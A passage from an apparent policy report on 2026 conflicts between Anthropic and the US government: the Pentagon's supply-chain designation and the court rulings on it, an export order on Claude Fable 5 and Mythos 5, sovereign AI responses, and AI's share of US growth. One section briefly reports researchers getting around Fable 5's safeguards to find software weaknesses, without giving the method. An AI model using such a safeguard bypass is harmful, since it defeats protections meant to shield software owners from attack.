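Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage. She reasoned that openly insisting on contract terms is quite different, even if officials find the company arrogant or hard to trust. She also found that the department had skipped safeguards in the law. It had not explained to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, and Michael had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his wider ban on business with contractors.

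On the constitutional claims, Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. In his assessment, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. The government later discussed cooperating with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared sabotage. But Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and she stressed that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

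The D.C. Circuit's majority thought motive was irrelevant under FASCSA. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. A supplier can do that with good intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The refusals are weak evidence about military systems because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic also worked with the agency to fix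 the problem.

The judges were suspicious of Anthropic's model as well as its conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions also fit every competitor's models. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so the government's distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left for singling the company out.

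Judge Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like the older law, targeted deliberate and deceptive acts. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would certainly count as manipulating its product if it were willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. A supplier's leverage comes mainly from its ability to refuse, so the majority in effect allowed the department to exclude a supplier for having leverage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send employees into a war zone without protection could now be a supply-chain risk.

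The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The courts conflict over free speech and due process. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its advocacy. Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety without any such penalty support that view, but the bans came a day after Amodei's public refusal and went far beyond declining to buy a product. Each court may be right about a different measure. Failed negotiations are an obvious reason to stop using Claude, but they don't explain barring every defence contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic.

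On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). The request was then still pending. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California case. For now, according to MeriTalk, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from defence contract work, but Lin's ruling against the broader restrictions remains in place.

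### How much the military needed Claude

The military used Claude mostly in the Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, which the data company Palantir operates. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to find and organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

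Hegseth had promised that the department would stop using Anthropic's products within six months, by late August. On 5 October, in answer to a question from the BBC, the department confirmed that it had stopped. The confirmation came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks after his deadline.

Accounts of the last few weeks conflict. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, several of them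 anonymous, who may not have known the state of every system. The main Maven functions may have moved early while others lagged, but neither report establishes this.

The court cases probably didn't cause the delay. Lin's injunction expressly left the department free to change providers by lawful means, and the D.C. Circuit never suspended the FASCSA exclusion. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that AI models "are not just plug and play", and attributed the delay to how deeply the military had built Claude into Maven.

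Some of the difficulty of replacing Claude has little to do with the model's quality. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, and a replacement presumably has to pass similar checks. Anthropic's own clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting, about three times as long as the 180 days the department allowed itself for the switch. A company starting that process in March could not have replaced Claude in time. Contractors' trade associations told Lin's court that their members also had to re-engineer products they sold to the government because those products contained Claude or work done with it.

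The department had good replacements for Claude. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He offered no measurements, and a former senior official told the BBC that the prospect of moving to OpenAI and other tools had caused concern at first.

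One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which had no way to build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. The account is therefore weak evidence of how Claude compares with its replacements, but it suggests that the software around a model can matter more to users than the choice of model.

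Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. He now wants several models. This is one of the remedies on Emerson's list, and it would have been easier to adopt before the dispute than during a war.

### How much Anthropic needed the Pentagon

The direct contract was small for Anthropic, so the Pentagon couldn't do much harm just by ending it. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. That is at most 0.7% of the $14 billion run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Reuters later reported, from a single source, that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which would reduce the share to about 0.15%.

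Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. A high estimate helped Anthropic's case, but the government submitted nothing to rebut it.

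The ban also affected business it didn't cover. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which wasn't involved in the dispute. Law firms had also warned clients who worked for the military to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A company that earns most of its money from the government can find a different AI supplier safer even before the courts make a final ruling on a ban.

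The government argued that Anthropic's rapid growth in the spring proved it had suffered no real harm. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had already blocked most of the restrictions. The growth suggests that Anthropic could manage without the department's own spending, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what would have happened if every defence contractor had been forced to choose between Claude and the Pentagon.

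Anthropic remains exposed under FASCSA, though less than Hegseth first intended. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, which it must do to enforce the restrictions broadly.

### Applying the bargaining example

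In the invented bargain at the start of the report, a company that would lose 10 elsewhere if it refused a deal had to accept a price of 30 instead of 35. The designation works in the same way but on a much larger scale. If $L$ is what the company loses elsewhere by refusing, the price becomes

$$p = c + \frac{V - c - o - L}{2},$$

where $V$ is still the value of the system to the government, $c$ the company's cost and $o$ the government's outside option. With the original numbers the price falls to the company's cost once $L$ reaches 100 − 20 − 50 = 30. Beyond that point a company that cared only about money would sell at a loss, or accept almost any clause, to escape the penalty.

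The military's dependence gave Anthropic some protection. When switching costs the government 60 instead of 20, its outside option is worth only 10, and the loss $L$ has to reach 70 before the price falls to cost. But a loss of 20 times the original price of 35 would be 700, far above either threshold. The state's strongest tool was therefore its power to exclude Anthropic from business with others, which was much stronger than its own spending.

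Anthropic refused anyway, and the formula can't explain why. The company told the court that dropping the exclusions would erode its founding purpose, so it evidently valued them for reasons beyond lost sales. It may also have expected judges to intervene, as Lin did 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. But it would have needed high confidence in the courts, because on these numbers even a one-in-twenty chance of the full loss means an expected loss of 35, which is already above the lower threshold.

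The threat also became less useful once the government had carried it out. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that the company could not have avoided the penalties simply by signing on 27 February. If so, signing would not have removed the stated danger, and a company has little reason to give in if it expects to be penalized either way.

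Neither side got the other to change its conduct. Anthropic kept its exclusions and lost the work, and the department held to its demand but had to replace Anthropic slowly during wartime. Both had alternatives to an agreement that were bad but bearable. Hegseth's orders may have had more effect on other AI companies and on contractors, whom Lin saw as the audience for a public example. That effect is hard to measure, because a supplier that accepts the "all lawful uses" clause may simply agree with it.

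The war made Claude more valuable to the military and a sudden replacement more dangerous, which would normally strengthen a supplier. Trump responded to that risk by threatening Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, although Amodei had already offered to help. But the war also strengthened the government in court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. This fits Fred Block's observation that business loses much of its power over the state in a major war.

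The government also had these legal tools only because Anthropic is an American company that sells to American contractors. Another country could have cancelled its own contracts, but it could not have told Boeing or Palantir which AI to use. The US government used its authority over American companies again in June 2026, when it issued an export order on another of Anthropic's models.

### Was it only retaliation?

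One could object that these events show a vindictive government and are weak evidence about economic dependence. *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that the officials' social media posts may expose an ideological motive, and notes that no American company had received such a designation before. Lin wrote in her March ruling that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. If she is right about the motive, a different administration might have let the contract lapse, which would have cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue.

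This limits what one can infer from the decision to switch. An angry customer will accept losses that a calm one would avoid, so the department's willingness to drop Claude doesn't prove that it could do so easily. Similarly, a company that refuses on principle may be giving up a great deal. What happened after both sides had decided is better evidence. Officials who wanted Claude gone still needed 220 days to confirm its removal, and people familiar with the matter said the department used it in a war for most of that time.

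Anger also doesn't explain everything the department did. Hegseth's rule on lawful use covered all AI suppliers and came before the ultimatum to Anthropic. By early October, relations had improved so much that Trump had met Amodei twice in a week and called him "great", yet the department still completed the removal. Officials may have been defending a position they had taken in court, or they may have wanted suppliers without conditions.

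The punishment could cost Anthropic billions because so many of its customers also wanted to sell to the military. That would have been equally true under a government with no grudge, so the wish to punish Anthropic doesn't explain the government's power to do so much damage. To tell whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's exclusions or to its public criticism, one would need a supplier that insisted on the same exclusions but never criticised the government in public. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns, so the events of 2026 offer no such comparison.

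## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and the countries it cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone, and most users didn't get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year was between a government and its own supplier, but the June order also affected users in allied countries that had no part in the argument.

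### The concern and Anthropic's objection

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards to block dangerous uses. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through this programme in early June.

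The government worried that people could get around those safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software, and their report reached officials. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, called the finding narrow and objected to recalling a commercial product over it. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures for doing so.

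Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, but the department had published no such assessment when it issued the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had conducted a review, because this kind of order doesn't require one.

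### A licence requirement for a conversation

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but applying one to an AI model was new.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these grounds to restrict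 every foreign person.

The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Claude receives only its answers, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the technology. Mayer Brown adds that the export control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote use, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

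The government's best reply is probably that access might transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. People can reconstruct human-readable source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy seems good, though distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code.

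Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Because no court settled whether the order was lawful, the government can make the same legal claim again. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government before a release.

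### How one company's obligation reached every user

The Commerce Department could cut off users in Britain and South Korea, despite having no authority over most people there, because it has authority over Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents and sends users the output, so foreign customers depend on the company for every answer. When it has to stop, they lose the service immediately, regardless of their contracts or their own governments' views.

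A country cut off from exports of physical goods can usually keep using what it has already bought, such as a machine that may run for a decade. Bristows, a British law firm, makes a similar comparison with American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed because encryption programs became freely available around the world. The most capable AI models are harder to spread in this way because their owners sell access over the internet and keep the software.

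The order reached Americans too because Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign. The company received the letter at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, and the order took effect at once. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) mentions reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Blocking users by location wouldn't have been enough to comply, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Some customers had also built Claude into their own products, so a request might come from an American company's server on behalf of an employee in Toronto.

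Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found this somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report. If Washington can't cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, it has a reason not to do so. Martin also warned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage.

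The protection he described is probably temporary. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while it was still negotiating access for foreign ones. Sorting customers by organisation was easy for Mythos 5, which had few approved customers. It would be harder for Fable 5, but a company that expects another order has good reason to start checking nationality. Once it does, an order against foreigners will disrupt Americans less, and Washington will have one less reason not to issue one.

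### An earlier case at the International Criminal Court

Europeans had already seen an American company's legal duties affect a foreign institution. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk penalties. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. Many Europeans took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court on Washington's behalf.

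Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts agree that Khan lost access while the court remained a customer. They leave open who decided to disconnect him, and whether the court did so itself to keep the rest of its service. For a state worried about dependence, the answer matters less than it might seem, because even if the court disconnected its own prosecutor for fear of losing Microsoft, American sanctions had still shaped its conduct through a supplier.

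The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a centre owned by the German government. The court could switch because email and word processing are old technologies with adequate substitutes. A government that lost access to the best AI models would have more trouble finding equally good ones.

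### What the order cost

Most users lost little in practice. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for many organisations to depend on it, and Key describes the disruption as minimal. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online, as did rival products. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* says British and European companies that had started to integrate Fable 5 probably had to return to earlier models, but it gives no measured losses. The National Law Review notes that some companies' software switches automatically to the newest model, so they had to find every place where this happened before they could be sure they were complying.

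These small losses are a poor guide to what a broader order would do. Suppose a company gains $V$ a year from the model it uses and $F$ from the best one still available to it. If the cut-off lasts $t$ years and switching costs $s$, the company loses

$$(V - F)\,t + s.$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $V$ at 100.

| What the order covers | Value of fallback per year | Switching cost | Loss over 19 days | Loss over a year |
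|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model only | 90 | 1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| All models from one company | 85 | 10 | 10.8 | 25 |
| All American frontier models | 50 | 25 | 27.6 | 75 |

The June order resembles the case in the first row, while European governments mostly worry about the case in the last. In a short cut-off, most of the loss comes from switching, and a customer can reduce it by preparing. In a long one, the quality of the fallback matters more, and an individual customer can do little to improve it.

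The order also harmed American customers. Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. That claim is doubtful, because Legion had used the model for only three days and had several good alternatives, and a plaintiff has reason to exaggerate. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more to the organisations that were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

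Anthropic lost about two and a half weeks of sales of its best public model, less whatever customers spent on its older ones. It has not published a figure for the loss. The timing was awkward because the company had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in its latest funding round, so uncertainty about whether it could sell its newest products abroad put far more money at risk than the missed sales did. Its revenue kept growing quickly into the summer, with no visible lasting damage.

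### The terms of return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, share information about serious failures of its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned in his letter that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. Some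 of these commitments continued existing cooperation, and Anthropic doesn't say exactly how much was new.

The government got more from Anthropic here than the Pentagon had. One possible reason is that the order blocked sales of the new models to everyone, while the Pentagon's main threat concerned customers who worked for the military. The demand was also easier to accept, because Anthropic already favoured government testing, whereas the Pentagon had asked it to give up two restrictions it considered part of its purpose. Two disputes with one company aren't enough to tell which reason mattered more.

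Other companies noticed the order. OpenAI was under no order itself, but at the government's request it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. It did so despite its view, quoted by Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

### What Britain, the European Union and South Korea did

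Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance".

Later in the year the British government began an urgent study of what it would cost the economy to lose new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti.bg reports that Britain is putting £1.1 billion into equipment and £500 million into a sovereign AI fund to build its own capacity. The total is roughly $2.1 billion at the report's exchange rates, or about 3% of the annual revenue run rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic at the end of July. The government also appointed a minister for AI and set up a task force in July, but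 Britain has not yet produced a substitute for the American models.

The European Commission responded mainly with statements. It said security measures should not discriminate against partners, and its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was "not a security risk". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also called for the quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The EU had made its largest financial commitment before the order, in February 2025, when the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. These centres could eventually support a strong European model, but developers would still have to build it.

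South Korea had the most specific plan. On 3 June its science ministry announced that the national internet security agency had secured access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Nine days later the US government restricted the newest version. An agreement with Anthropic could not bind the US government, and the company had no right to supply a model it had been forbidden to export.

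In 2025, the South Korean government had started a competition to build a national AI model, supplying chips to the contestants. Four companies remained in June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. In July, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that fears about access had also sped up work on a model for protecting critical infrastructure. The government expects to choose two finalists in the competition in February 2027. It plans to start a separate programme the following month, worth 4.7 trillion won, to build a frontier model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes doubts about how the two efforts will fit together. South Korea may still succeed, but as of October 2026 the competition had no winner and the second programme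 had not started.

### Would sovereign AI have helped?

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean national control over models, chips and data centres, each of which gives a different kind of protection. A data centre in Manchester would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order there. A national model would have stayed available, but users wanted Fable 5 because it was better than the alternatives. Control of chips matters over a longer period, since a country that can't buy new ones falls behind even if it owns its models and data centres.

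The case against full independence is mostly about scale. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5 at all. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that the French company Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks both large data centres and enough electricity. No country is independent at every level, and even the United States relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

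Others in the same debate want Europe to try. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built up together to compete with American firms. Airbus did catch up, which offers some hope. But airliners change slowly and stay in service for decades. Because a new AI model can seem outdated within a year, a European project would have to keep catching up with companies that already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their products.

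Partial protection seems more realistic. Mint's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* accepts that countries can still gain some protection from coercion. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy says digital sovereignty doesn't require self-sufficiency, only the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. A government can aim for that by keeping a tested fallback, even a worse one, for its most important services. In the formula above, this lowers $s$ and sets a minimum for $F$.

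Using several suppliers also helps, but a second American supplier would not protect against a US order covering both. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) therefore advises South Korea to reduce its dependence on any single country as well as any single company.

Legal guarantees are another option. Röttger suggests contracts that tie access to investment in data centres, backed by a credible threat of trade measures. A University of Surrey paper advises governments to negotiate guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The Surrey advice fits the events of June better, because the company never wanted to stop the service. Even a treaty would help only if breaking it would hurt the United States, which is presumably why Röttger adds the trade threat.

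A more ambitious idea is for a country to become indispensable. A British minister told the House of Lords that the country wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without", and The Dong-A Ilbo cites the Netherlands and ASML as a model. ASML gives the Dutch government a seat in negotiations over export controls. But withholding lithography machines to regain access to a chatbot would hurt ASML, its customers and probably the Netherlands' own chip supply. Threatening to cut off a vital supply is a more convincing deterrent against a large attack than against a fairly small one like the June order.

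### How far open-weight models reduce the exposure

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once a hospital or ministry has a copy, an order to the developer can't make the model stop working, and the American government has no practical way to recall the copy. The government would also have less legal basis for an order like the one in June, because American export rules exempt software that is already widely available. For countries in the lower rows of the table, open-weight models are probably the cheapest protection against being cut off.

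A government can keep using the open-weight models it has already downloaded, but it has no guarantee of getting newer ones. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights, so he wants Europe to have several developers of its own. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on future releases would partly replace dependence on one foreign state with dependence on another. Running a large model for a whole public service also takes many advanced chips, most of them from American companies whose exports the US government can restrict.

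The harm from switching to a weaker model depends on the task. A tax office that uses AI to summarise letters may lose little by replacing Fable 5 with last year's open-weight model. In cyber defence, however, an attacker with a newer model may find weaknesses that the defender's older one misses. Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the weaknesses in Amazon's report, but by Anthropic's account those were routine, and Mythos 5 is far better at the difficult ones. The South Korean security agency joined Project Glasswing to get that advantage, which open-weight models cannot yet provide.

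Washington publicly asked foreign governments for nothing in return for restoring access to Fable 5, so the June order doesn't show how it would use this power against an ally. British officials asked for access, and Britain regained it when Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department. If Washington had demanded a change in British policy, ministers would have had to weigh that demand against losing the best models for months, possibly from several American companies. Their study of the economic cost is an attempt to estimate that loss before anyone forces them to choose.

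## The AI investment boom and American regulation, 2025–2026

In June 2026 the US government made one AI company withdraw its two newest models, with no visible effect on the American economy. Restraining the whole industry would be riskier. Four technology companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. If a new law made that spending less profitable, officials could face slower growth, falling share prices and lower tax revenue. Officials who hold back for fear of this are responding to structural power. The actual risk depends on how much the economy relies on AI spending.

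### How much of American growth comes from AI

The best-known estimate comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth, and that without this investment the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

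A small sector can account for most of GDP growth if it expands quickly while the rest of the economy barely grows, as happened in the first half of the year. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, or about 1.6% on average, so Furman's 92% comes to roughly 1.5 percentage points. If the rest of the economy had contributed 2 points, the same investment would have accounted for 43% of growth (1.5 ÷ 3.5).

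Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed that growth in other sectors might have made up about half of the lost growth. On that guess, the economy would still have grown by a little under 1%.

His figure also leaves out imports, which matter because of how statisticians add up GDP:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M,$$

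where $C$ is consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. If a company spends 100 on servers and 75 of that goes to foreign suppliers, $I$ rises by 100, $M$ by 75 and GDP by 25. The imports haven't reduced American output. Statisticians subtract them because $I$ already includes them and GDP should count only what the country produces. ColoradoBiz gives a homelier example from Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis: when a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, GDP records mostly the $500 difference.

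American investment in AI equipment depends unusually heavily on imports. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has most of them made in Asia, and other firms assemble many of the servers in Mexico. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted these imports from technology investment, which reduced its contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. They estimated that it accounted for around 20% of growth over the first nine months of the year, far less than consumer spending, although their rounded quarterly figures add up to nearer 15%.

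At the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade in computers. Some imported computers go to households, so they counted only a fraction of this trade,

$$w = \frac{\text{capital goods}}{\text{capital goods} + \text{consumer goods}},$$

calculated separately for imports and exports. The result is still rough. National accounts have no line for AI, and spending on power facilities includes projects that have nothing to do with it.

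Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, used several definitions to estimate technology's share of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The broadest definition gave 50%. Excluding equipment such as photocopiers and medical instruments reduced the share to 44%, and subtracting imports reduced it to 36%. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports these figures.

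| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, reported by Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | no figure |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | no figure | about 20% of growth |
| Federal Reserve economists, reported by Axios | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Federal Reserve economists, reported by Axios | First quarter of 2026 | about 1.18 points | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) |
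| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

Some estimates are even lower. Tom's Hardware reports that Goldman Sachs's chief economist put AI's boost to the economy in 2025 at "basically zero", and that the analyst Joseph Politano attributed 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth to AI.

The most recent data are hard to interpret. Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of AI investment. But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that computer and software investment added about as much to GDP growth as the related imports subtracted. A single quarter can mislead, however, because equipment may arrive in one quarter and enter the investment figures in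 the next. Full-year estimates are more reliable, and about a third seems a fair estimate of AI investment's share of growth in the year to mid-2026.

The figure that subtracts imports is the better guide for a worried official, because a company that stopped building data centres would also stop importing servers. But all these figures measure contributions to growth, so the contribution would disappear if AI investment levelled off, and a fall in investment would reduce GDP. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. A return to the earlier level would remove about $96 billion a quarter, or 1.2% of a $31 trillion economy, before subtracting imports and projects in other countries.

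The four companies together plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole of 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns many warehouses.

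### Share prices and California's budget

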